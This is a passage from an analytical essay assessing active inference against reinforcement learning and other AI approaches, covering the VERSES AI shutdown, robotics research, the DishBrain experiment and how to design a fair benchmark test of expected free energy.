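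In the second stage, developers usually use reinforcement learning. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described an influential version in 2022. People ranked several answers to the same request, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and the language model learned to give answers that the second network scored highly. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that automatic checks of answers to mathematics and programming problems could replace the human rankings. Its model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Neither paper mentions active inference. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish only outlines of how they train their newest models, so their methods could draw on active inference, but no public evidence suggests that they do.

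The objective in the second stage does have the form of a variational free energy. Ouyang and colleagues penalised the model for drifting too far from the original one. With y for an answer, r(y) for its score, q for the model in training, p₀ for the original model and β for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

E_q[r(y)] − β D(q ‖ p₀)

Reversing the sign and dividing by β gives a quantity to minimise:

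E_q[ln q(y) − ln(p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is F, where the guess is the new model and the generative model is the original model reweighted by the exponential of the score divided by β. For example, if the original model produces two answers with equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, then the best new model produces the higher-scoring answer with probability 0.88.

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley explained this connection in 2022. Buckley had worked on active inference with Millidge, so a researcher from that field helped interpret a mainstream method. But the method predated their explanation, and the formula is a case of control as inference, which was already used in reinforcement learning. The formula has no information-gain term, and some later developers have dropped the penalty.

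### Two other research programmes

Reinforcement learning is a demanding comparison for active inference because it is a far larger field. The research programme of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is more similar to active inference. LeCun also rejects the mainstream route to general AI and wants agents to plan with a learned world model. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network receives part of an image or video and predicts a summary of the missing part, not its pixels.

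| Programme | Main objective | A leading public result | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Maximise accumulated reward | Superhuman play at Go; reasoning in language models | A standard stage in training language models |
| JEPA | Predict summaries of missing or future images | Control of robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories | Mostly research |
| Active inference | Minimise variational and expected free energy | Fast learning of some simple arcade games | Research and a few small companies |

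The robot result comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. The model learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robots. Researchers gave it a picture of the goal, and it searched for actions whose predicted outcome resembled that picture. Robots controlled this way could pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

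JEPA does not minimise variational free energy, because it does not have to model the pixels. The planner in V-JEPA 2 has no information-gain term, although its goal picture could be called a prior preference. The success of V-JEPA 2 supports the general idea of planning with a world model, which proponents of active inference share, but not the parts distinctive to active inference.

JEPA and active inference differ less in adoption, since few commercial products use either. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion within months. Investors will evidently back a minority approach before it has customers, at least when the company's founder has LeCun's record in machine learning.

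### The end of AI research at VERSES

VERSES AI had accumulated losses of $154.5 million by the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators. Some of these losses came from payments made in shares rather than cash. The company's product, Genius, was software for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty. After trials in several industries, the company decided to concentrate on investment funds, which could use Genius to compare how different mixes of assets might perform.

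In the last nine months of 2025, VERSES earned $818,632 and lost $25.0 million. In the final quarter, one customer supplied 92% of revenue, and serving customers cost 70% of revenue. The company spent $3.3 million on research and development that quarter and ended it with $67,954 in cash. It had also recorded a $9.6 million liability for a legal claim.

In November 2025, an investor agreed to provide VERSES AI with 14 million Canadian dollars in rescue funding, but the company received less than that. The investor paid only 700,000 at the start, and the later instalments would shrink if the share price stayed below 7.75 Canadian dollars. By 16 January 2026, the price was 1.45. That day, VERSES AI announced in *VERSES® Restructures to Focus on Core Target Market* (2026) that it was cutting its staff by about half. In February, VERSES AI (2026) announced that its founders, Gabriel René and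 Dan Mapes, had resigned "for personal reasons".

The remaining managers were still optimistic in public. In a webinar on 18 February, VERSES AI (2026) told investors that it had completed three pilot projects with an asset manager overseeing more than $100 billion, and that Friston was still chief scientist. The company also said its results on video games and simulated household tasks had proved that its tools "think and learn like the human brain". The results could not prove this, because neither test compared the tools with a brain.

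On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development and look for another line of business. The board cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of product development and the time needed to reach commercial revenue. Attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed. The president and the chief technology officer resigned over disagreements about unpaid wages and other matters. Friston also resigned, but the announcement gave no reason.

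### Why the closure is weak evidence about the theory

Young technology companies often fail, even when their technology is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company like VERSES would have an 80% chance of failing if active inference were commercially valuable and a 95% chance if it were not. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that active inference was commercially valuable should lower that to 46% after the company failed.

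The board's reference to product development is more relevant than the shortage of cash, because it suggests that Genius was not ready to sell widely. But slow development could result from bad management, a difficult market or software that needed too much adjustment for each client. Portfolio analysis is also a poor test of expected free energy, because a fund comparing investments mostly needs good forecasts and has few chances to act just to learn.

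The same reasoning would have applied if Genius had made a fortune, since its success might have come from a good interface or a well-built Bayesian model. An experiment that removes the information-gain term from an agent is much more informative about the term than the financial results of a company that uses it.

### What remains active

At least two small companies connected with the field have continued after VERSES's research ended. The University of Twente still described Ramstead as co-founder of Noumenal Labs in September 2026. Lazy Dynamics grew out of de Vries's circle at Eindhoven and works on commercial uses of Bayesian inference. De Vries thanks its staff for bringing the technology to real applications, and also acknowledges support from GN Advanced Science, part of the hearing-aid maker GN. This shows that industry is still interested, but not that customers get better results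 from active inference than from other methods.

Academic robotics is more active. Shingo Murata of Keio University argues that today's robots imitate demonstrations well but cannot explore, so a robot that fails may repeat the same action. In *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, Murata (2026) describes older active-inference programs as "limited to toy problems" and replaces their tables of probabilities with neural networks.

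The resulting planner uses a diffusion model, trained on demonstrations, to propose several sequences of actions. A world model then predicts the images the robot would see if it followed each one. The planner uses these images to estimate each sequence's expected free energy, favouring both the preferred outcome and images that would change the robot's beliefs.

Murata's world model extends PlaNet's by letting some hidden variables change slowly and others quickly, which helps it predict long videos. It scored 0.46 on a measure of similarity to the real video, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.37 for the original design and 0.40 for the best other model with several timescales. This is a useful improvement, but it does not depend on expected free energy, and a reinforcement learner could use the same model.

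In this work, ideas again pass mostly from machine learning to active inference. Murata takes the proposal mechanism and the basic world model from mainstream machine learning and adds a different way to choose between plans. This is sensible because it lets active inference benefit from progress elsewhere. It also means proponents have to defend only the narrower claim that active inference scores plans better, rather than that it is a complete alternative to deep learning.

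### Millidge and Ramstead look back

Millidge began a doctorate hoping that active inference would fix some of the weaknesses of reinforcement learning, but finished it doubtful. Looking back in 2024, Millidge argued that the two approaches are so similar that programmers can transfer algorithms between them. Millidge also argued that, since both could use the same neural networks, active inference might have a practical advantage only in exploration.

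Millidge traced the exploration bonus to a difference between two kinds of goal. An agent can try to get the outcomes it likes most, or it can try to make the whole distribution of its outcomes match a preferred one. Suppose an agent's preference is 70% tea and 30% coffee. With the first kind of goal, it always chooses tea. With the second, it chooses tea 70% of the time. The second kind of goal also makes the agent seek information, because the divergence it minimises splits into three parts:

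D(q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o)) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − information gain − ambiguity

An agent can therefore reduce the divergence by finding either informative observations or noisy ones, such as the results of coin tosses. Expected free energy adds the ambiguity back, which cancels the reward for noise but keeps the reward for information.

Millidge found this illuminating but doubted that it was more useful in practice than adding an ordinary exploration bonus to a reinforcement learner. The agent that Nuijten and de Vries tested in November 2026 partly addresses that doubt, since its information term needed no retuning between tasks. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage holds on larger tasks.

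Millidge also argues that, across Bayesian methods, the best way to approximate a posterior at scale is usually to represent it with a neural network and train the network by gradient descent, despite the many sophisticated alternatives statisticians have invented. An engineer can use this method without understanding much of the theory behind it. The history of the variational autoencoder supports Millidge only in part, because its inventors needed a good grasp of variational inference to make the method possible.

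Millidge was more hopeful about agents with structured models, whose parts have a clear meaning and allow more efficient inference than gradient descent. AXIOM, which appeared the following year, is such an agent, and its fast learning suggests that Millidge was right to favour them. Millidge also considered the neuroscientific evidence for active inference fairly weak, and now prefers to study the brain's algorithms directly instead of looking for a known Bayesian method in them.

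Ramstead, who used to direct research at VERSES, is less pessimistic. In the abstract where he concedes that the principle has in some respects "yet to live up to the hype", he also calls it potentially "extremely useful". He notes that admirers rank the principle with Darwin's theory of evolution and have offered it as a theory of consciousness, of meaning and of every "thing", and that these descriptions can hardly all be true. His admission therefore covers much more than AI. It is evidence that a committed supporter recognises that some claims are exaggerated, but the abstract does not list the applications that have disappointed.

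### De Vries's case for robots

De Vries makes the most detailed recent engineering case for using active inference in robots. Language models rival experts at writing software, but de Vries suspects that a team of human toddlers would beat the champion humanoid robots at football. A robot has to act before a deadline, often with missing data and a draining battery, while the number of things around it keeps changing. Engineers cannot write a separate program for every combination of these conditions.

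De Vries's remedy is to run all of the robot's calculations as message passing on a factor graph, a diagram that divides a large probability model into small parts with a few variables each. It works as follows:

1. Each part multiplies the messages from its neighbours by its own local probabilities.
2. It sums over the variables that the next neighbour does not need, and sends on the result.
3. Where messages about a variable meet, their product gives the robot's belief about that variable.
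4. A part recalculates only when one of its incoming messages changes.

Dividing the work this way saves a lot of computation. In de Vries's example, seven variables can each take ten values. Finding the probability of one value of one variable directly means adding up a million terms, while message passing needs about 1,200. A robot that runs out of time can act on its current estimates, and one with a low battery can send fewer messages, which gives a less accurate answer. If a camera fails, the rest of the graph can keep working.

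These advantages are real, but they come from message passing, which is older than the free-energy principle. Many robots already use factor graphs to map their surroundings and work out where they are. Active inference adds the proposal to handle planning and learning in the same way, so that engineers no longer have to connect separate modules and chip designers can repeat one simple unit. This might make robots more reliable. But separate modules let engineers choose the best method for each job and replace one without disturbing the others.

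De Vries also argues that an agent needs explicit beliefs in order to explore well. If an agent represents its uncertainty only as a single number, it has no information about what it is uncertain of, so it cannot work out which action would reduce that uncertainty. This is a good argument against crude novelty bonuses, but not against reinforcement learners such as VIME, which also have explicit beliefs.

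De Vries calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated". Most of the claimed benefits have been demonstrated only in small experiments, not on large robots working in real time. The best open-source toolbox, RxInfer, is not yet as robust or as well documented as engineers expect, and few people know enough about probabilistic inference, factor graphs and embedded systems to build such robots. Meanwhile, robots that use mainstream methods keep improving. Murata's slides include a report from the company Physical Intelligence that its π0.6 model could reliably fold laundry and fully assembled a box in 20% of attempts, without extra training for either task.

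### Neurons that play Pong

Some proponents point to living neurons instead of robots. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, reported an experiment called DishBrain. They grew human or rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified game of Pong. Electrical pulses indicated the position of the ball, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable pulse after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The free-energy principle suggested that they would act to avoid the unpredictable stimulation. Kagan and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes, but not in the control conditions.

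The effect was small. Leventov cites DishBrain in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, and a commenter there points out that the average rally was only about one hit long. Rallies were slightly longer after the first five minutes than during them. The commenter adds that the paddle seems to cover almost half the screen, so luck alone would produce a similar score. If a paddle hits a fraction h of balls, the average number of hits before a miss is h/(1 − h), which is 1 when h is one half. An increase from 1.0 to 1.2 hits per rally, for example, would mean hitting 55% of balls instead of 50%.

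The commenter suspected that the paper was "statistical spin". Leventov replied that published criticism by other scientists did not seem to treat the result as a statistical failure, but acknowledged having only skimmed the paper. Much of that criticism concerned the paper's use of "sentience". The difference from the control conditions is some evidence that the neurons learned, but they did not play Pong well.

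The experiment is even less decisive about why the neurons improved. Leventov thinks the improvement would be hard to explain without active inference, but concedes that a form of reinforcement learning would make the same predictions at this scale. A simpler explanation is that random stimulation disrupts whatever activity led to a miss, while activity that leads to a hit persists. Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom had already trained cultured neurons in 2001 by switching off stimulation when the neurons responded as desired. Kagan and colleagues did get the idea for a particular kind of feedback from the free-energy principle, so it deserves credit as a source of experiments, but the result has not given machine learning a better algorithm.

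### The argument from unequal resources

Supporters of active inference can fairly object to comparing their field with the largest AI companies. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Best Practice AI's news digest *Anthropic Negotiates, OpenAI Spends Billions, and Nvidia Tests Investor Nerves* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI would take less than two days to spend as much as VERSES lost in its whole history, and less than an hour to spend VERSES's research budget for the last quarter of 2025.

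Staffing and hardware add to the disadvantage. De Vries writes that the field recruits mainly from theoretical neuroscience, philosophy and mathematical physics, where people have little reason to build reliable software. Graphics processors are very good at the large matrix multiplications in ordinary neural networks, but much less suited to handling many small messages that arrive at irregular times. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines rather than because it is better.

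This is a good explanation for why no large language model or commercial robot has been built on active inference, but it is less convincing for small experiments. In 2012, AlexNet took less than a week to train on two consumer graphics cards. Kingma and Welling did not need a large company to show that the variational autoencoder worked. These methods attracted money because other researchers could quickly reproduce a clear advantage. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because deep learning benefited from cheap processors that happened to suit it, but small control tasks also run well on those processors.

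A lack of money also doesn't explain every choice the field made. VERSES could afford to write ten new games and run AXIOM and two baselines on all of them, but it did not test another object-based reinforcement learner. In the last quarter of 2024, it spent $1.25 million on marketing and investor relations and $3.0 million on research and development. The networks in Nuijten and de Vries's experiments were so small that researchers could have afforded similar comparisons years earlier.

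## What a fair test of the theory's practical value would require

When an active-inference agent beats its rivals, it is usually unclear how much active inference contributed. Mainstream machine learning researchers have had the same problem with their own methods and measured how much unfair comparisons can mislead, so the remedies are well known. One moderately sized experiment could include most of them. The free-energy principle itself needs a different kind of test.

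### Choosing the tasks and preparing the rivals

People who design both an agent and its test tend to make the test suit the agent, even if they don't mean to. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, calls this experimenter bias, and recommends Atari games partly because professional designers made them for people to enjoy. VERSES wrote the games it tested AXIOM on. Kaul and colleagues chose the bat length in JAXbounce after trying three lengths with the agents they planned to compare. Neither choice was improper, but success on such a test may not carry over to other people's problems.

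Using other people's tasks doesn't help much if researchers can pick which ones to report. Castro compared DQN, an early deep reinforcement learner, with its successor Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, and the ranking changed dramatically with the subset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting rankings of ten algorithms that learn from fixed datasets, even across subsets as large as established benchmarks. Experimenters should therefore commit to a complete published set of tasks and tune their agents on separate ones.

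The rival methods also need as much tuning as the new one. A team reported that its agent SimPLe beat Rainbow on Atari 100k, but Castro notes that Rainbow did much better once other researchers tuned it properly. *AXIOM* ran the baseline BBF with learning settings that BBF's developers had chosen for runs ten times as long. A fair test would give every agent the same number of trial settings and the same computing time to try them. Months of informal tuning during development are harder to match, so it would be best for experts in each method to tune their own agent.

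Studies of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, show how much a comparison can depend on tuning the baseline well. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimisers and attributes many claimed improvements over the standard one, AdamW, to poor tuning of AdamW. Some advantages survive fair tuning. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), two rivals substantially outperformed a well-tuned AdamW on one of the four tasks, though on two other tasks no rival beat it.

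The agents should also start with the same prior knowledge, because built-in assumptions like AXIOM's can matter more than how an agent scores its plans. For Atari, researchers can use OCAtari, a version of the games that supplies information about the objects on the screen.

Experimenters should also report data and computing separately, because an agent can often use less of one by using more of the other. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF together on Atari 100k and averaged their estimates. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average person scores 1, the result rose from 0.84 to 0.96 with the same amount of play, but training took eight times as much computing. A single BBF enlarged to about the size of all five copies combined scored only 0.72, so the gain did not come from size alone.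 The extra computing could be worthwhile for a robot that wears out, but not for a simulator.

Crediting active inference with a success also requires an ablation, which tests whether the agent does worse without the component the theory contributed. Experimenters should retune the agent after removing that component, since the remaining settings may have suited only the full version. They should also choose tasks where the component could affect performance, because otherwise removing it would make no difference even if it is useful elsewhere.

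### Measuring the result

Two runs of the same agent can end with very different scores, because chance affects the initial network, the environment and the agent's exploration. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five agents 100 times each on the Atari 100k benchmark. They then drew small random sets of these runs to see what a team with less computing power would have reported. Most published results came from three or five runs, which left the median score so uncertain that an agent may have been better than one with a higher published score.

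Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They also recommend resampling the runs many times to show how far the average could vary by chance. On the 26 Atari games, this method gave good estimates of the uncertainty with ten runs per game. A single task provides far fewer scores to pool. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), ten runs on one task gave misleading results, and estimating the uncertainty took about 20 runs and the average about 30.

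Researchers should choose the measure of success before they see any results, because different measures can favor different methods. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an interquartile mean of 1.070 on Atari 100k for a new method, compared with 1.045 for BBF. But BBF has the higher ordinary mean, 2.247 against 1.799, because a few games on which agents far outscore people can dominate that average.

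The scoring procedure also matters. Some teams reported the best score an agent reached during training, while others reported its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues used the best score during training for an older agent, it scored far above a newer one that had supposedly beaten it. The games themselves can also differ. Castro found that ending an episode when the player loses a life can greatly change DQN's score, and popular software libraries differ on whether they do this by default.

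Independent replication guards against mistakes and lucky choices that the original team cannot see. Rerunning the original code with the same random seeds, as Soothsayer probably did for AXIOM, checks only that the code produces the published numbers. A second team should use new seeds, preferably write its own version of the code, and rerun the rival methods instead of copying their scores. To save computing, Feigenbaum and colleagues ran BBF with a quarter of its usual number of updates per step, which is why their BBF scored 0.84 and the published one 1.045. Their own method scored 0.96, which is higher than their BBF score but lower than the published one.

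An advantage at one scale may disappear at another. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that the best alternatives' speedup over AdamW shrank to a factor of 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Predictive coding matched backpropagation in networks with five layers but fell far behind in networks with 18. A fair test should therefore vary model size, task difficulty and training length.

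### Which benchmark to use

Atari 100k is a good test of whether an agent is competitive overall, but its 26 games would reveal little about information gain because, as Feigenbaum and colleagues point out, they do not require advanced exploration. The leading scores are also hard to rank, because the comparison that gives 1.070 as the best interquartile mean leaves out EfficientZero V2, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names as the best agent at the time.

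Craftax-Classic is more suitable. The player must find food, fight enemies, make tools and eventually mine a diamond. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reached 69.7% of the maximum reward after a million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for people. According to *SCALAR* (2026), every map has at least one diamond, but most of the agents tested in that paper collect one in only 35–40% of episodes because they rarely survive long enough to search properly.

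Practice alone does not solve this. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a standard reinforcement learner that, after 10 billion training steps, found a diamond in only 35% of episodes, though it earned nearly every other achievement in each one. An agent playing Craftax needs to know both the rules, which stay the same, and the layout of the current map, which changes. Proponents say that expected free energy values both kinds of knowledge in the same unit, so Craftax would test a central claim of the theory. Craftax is independent of active inference but not of reinforcement learning, since Danijar Hafner developed both Crafter, the game it reproduces, and the reinforcement learner Dreamer.

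| Benchmark | What it measures | Strong published result | Suitability for testing expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | Play on 26 games after 100,000 steps | Interquartile mean of 1.07, where a person scores 1 | Low, because the games need little exploration |
| Craftax-Classic | Survival, tool-making and search on changing maps | 69.7% of maximum reward after a million steps | High |
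| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out rules and goals without instructions | GPT-6 Astra, about as efficient as people once it understands an environment | High, if the agents start with similar knowledge |
| JAXbounce | Catching a ball despite noisy observations | 90%, 90% and 67% of balls in three scenarios, from clean images | Low, unless the rules are unknown |

ARC-AGI-3 is a poor first test because an agent could fail there for many reasons unrelated to how it values information, though success there would be more impressive. JAXbounce is useful for studying noise, but it still lacks results for a reinforcement learner. In the demonstration with friction, its designers multiplied the preference term by five and capped the information term at 1,000. Those settings are hand-chosen weights, like the one in AXIOM.

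### An experiment with six agents

Suppose researchers build two world models for Craftax-Classic. The object-based model represents each creature and plant separately and applies the same rules to all members of a kind. The neural model predicts the next state with a general-purpose network. Both receive the game's symbolic observations, which list what is on each visible square, so neither has to learn to recognize objects from pixels. Both also estimate their own uncertainty.

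Each world model is then combined with three ways of scoring plans:

- **Expected free energy**, with one temperature for all tasks.
- **Reward only**, which uses the same preferences without the information terms.
- **Reward plus a tuned exploration bonus** from mainstream reinforcement learning.

The bonus must not be information gain itself, or the third kind of agent could become a copy of the first. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) compares several alternatives on Craftax-Classic, each as the agent's only reward. A new bonus, C-TeC, led to more achievements than established methods such as random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a predictor network has not yet learned.

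All six agents should use the same planner, and it must let later actions depend on what the agent sees along the way. Otherwise the reward-only agents would ignore useful clues, as in the example of the prize and the cue.

Proponents should also commit to one version of expected free energy in advance, because the details can change the balance between reward and exploration. Nuijten and de Vries acknowledge that their score adds up the information from each step as if the agent learned nothing on the way. For a plan that spends 40 steps in one unfamiliar situation, with three state dimensions and φᵀSφ = 1, their formula gives 40 × 1.04 = 41.6 nats, while the information from all 40 steps together is only 1.5 × ln(1 + 40) = 5.6 nats.

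The researchers try the same number of settings for each agent on Craftax-Classic. They then fix the settings, run new seeds for the main result, and repeat the test on the full version of Craftax without retuning. The full version has nine floors, and its diamonds are five times rarer, with none guaranteed. If a common unit for reward and information is as useful as proponents hope, expected free energy should handle this change better than a bonus whose weight the researchers chose for the easier game.

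The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a rough formula is

runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 23 runs per agent (16 × 6²/5²). Ten runs per agent would be enough to reliably detect only differences of 7.6 points or more. Supporters of each approach could tune their own agents and hand them to a neutral team for the final runs.

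### How to read the results

The scores below are invented. The first number in each pair is for the object-based model and the second is for the neural model.

| Invented outcome | Reward only | Expected free energy | Reward plus tuned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model does the work | 60 / 40 | 61 / 41 | 61 / 41 |
| Any good exploration method helps | 60 / 40 | 70 / 50 | 70 / 50 |
| Expected free energy explores best | 60 / 40 | 70 / 50 | 63 / 43 |
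| Expected free energy needs the object-based model | 60 / 40 | 75 / 40 | 62 / 42 |

VERSES compared an active-inference agent that had a structured model with reward maximisers that had neural networks. The equivalent comparison here is between the object-based agent that uses expected free energy and the neural agent that uses only reward. The active-inference agent leads by 21, 30, 30 and 35 points in the four outcomes. Each lead is large enough to attract attention, but they mean very different things.

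With E for expected free energy and R for reward only, the lead splits into three parts:

lead = (R_object − R_neural) + (E_neural − R_neural) + [(E_object − R_object) − (E_neural − R_neural)]

The lead of 21 is the sum of what the better world model contributes alone, what the objective contributes alone, and what the two contribute only in combination. If these are 20, 1 and 0, nearly all of the lead comes from the world model, so engineers should copy the model and can ignore expected free energy.

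If any good exploration method helps, the 30-point lead splits into 20 + 10 + 0, but the tuned bonus earns the same 10 points. Active inference would still have a practical advantage if it kept those 10 points on the full version of Craftax and the bonus did not. If expected free energy explores best, the tuned bonus recovers only 3 of the 10 points. That result would be strong evidence for the theory's way of scoring plans.

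The last outcome splits into 20 + 0 + 15. It could occur if the neural model estimated its own uncertainty poorly, so that its agent looked for information in the wrong places. This outcome would support the proponents who say that their ideas work only as a package, and an experiment that used only the neural model would not have revealed it.

One more control would show how the information term helps. The researchers could train a reward-only agent's world model on the experience that the expected-free-energy agent collected. If the reward-only agent then performed as well, the benefit would have come from better training data. If it still performed worse, the information term must also help the agent search each new map.

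### Testing a theory instead of an agent

This experiment could not test the free-energy principle itself, because the principle would be true of all six agents whatever the results. A theory can still contribute to engineering by leading people to good methods, and there are two ways to check whether it has.

One requirement is to estimate whether researchers would have found the method without the theory, and how much later. The evidence for this can only be indirect. The theory was probably dispensable if other people reached the same method independently, as with the variational autoencoder, or had already published something close to it, as with information gain. It deserves more credit if the inventors relied on it when they could easily have chosen another approach, or if others with the same tools had missed the idea for years.

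SMiRL does fairly well on this test. Its inventors cited Friston for the idea of making an agent seek familiar states, while most exploration methods at the time rewarded novelty. Researchers who thought only in terms of novelty might have taken longer to try the opposite. The case for DAIF is less certain. Active inference led its inventors, Akgül and colleagues, to change the critic, but researchers in distributional reinforcement learning were already studying uncertainty about rewards and might soon have tried something similar.

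The other test is whether anyone used the theory to predict what would work. The prediction has to come before the result, and it should differ from what rival theories imply. Greg Yang and colleagues provided a good example in 2022. They used a mathematical theory of very wide networks to work out how to scale a network so that the best learning rate for a small version would also suit a large one. They tuned a language model with 40 million parameters, used the settings for one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a model of that size.

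Active inference has less evidence in its favor so far. Nuijten and de Vries fixed their experimental conditions in advance, and the information term helped when the goal was too far away to plan for, but anyone who believed in exploration bonuses would have expected that. The explanation of why information gain hurt AXIOM on the road-crossing game came after the result. Friston has long viewed the brain as a generative model, but that view counts as a forecast of language models only if it singled out predicting the next word in huge collections of text as the way to build them.

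Proponents could make a sharper forecast from a formula they already have. In Nuijten and de Vries's agent, the information gain from a step is proportional to the number of state dimensions, so a task with ten times as many dimensions would produce ten times the information gain if the agent were equally uncertain about each. To keep the same balance with reward, the temperature should then fall from 1 to 0.1. Proponents could publish that value before running the larger task. If 0.1 proved close to the best setting, engineers would have a reason to consult the theory before tuning. The same calculation would work for VIME's bonus, so a success would be stronger evidence for measuring exploration in nats than for active inference.

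### Whether benchmarks can judge a principle

Some defenders would say it is a mistake to judge the free-energy principle by how well an agent plays games. Friston compares it to Hamilton's principle, the modern form of the principle of least action, which nobody judges by benchmark scores. According to Hamilton's principle, a mechanical system moves between two configurations along a path for which tiny changes to the path leave the action unchanged to a first approximation. The action is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over time.

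The objection is right that a bad agent cannot refute the principle. The objection also has some sympathy within reinforcement learning. Castro argues that researchers in the field care too much about scores and too little about understanding why agents behave as they do. But Castro wants them to keep using benchmarks, and to answer better questions with them.

Proponents who accept the objection can no longer cite AXIOM's wins as evidence for the principle, because they have agreed that an agent's failure would not count against it. Nor can they argue that engineers should prefer active inference because it follows from a law that every persisting system obeys, since a robot that maximises reward and keeps itself in working order obeys that law too.

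Supporters could still defend the free-energy principle as a way of organising knowledge, but Hamilton's principle sets a high standard there. For a double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, a physicist can write down the kinetic and potential energy in terms of two angles and derive the equations of motion without calculating the forces in the rods. Hamilton's principle has also led to better simulation software. Programmers can apply it directly to a simulation's small time steps, which gives methods known as variational integrators. Their energy errors usually stay small over very long simulations, while those of many ordinary methods keep growing. No experiment could refute Hamilton's principle, but it has still produced tools that perform measurably better in fair comparisons.

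The closest equivalent for the free-energy principle is de Vries's claim that it would make robots easier to design and repair. An experiment with engineers could test this, but game scores could not. Equally skilled teams would program the same robot and then adapt it to a series of changes, such as a new sensor or a failed motor, while observers recorded the hours they spent and the faults that remained. One team would use active inference with message passing, and another would connect conventional modules. A third should combine message passing with an ordinary reward-based planner, to show whether message passing alone accounts for any time saved.
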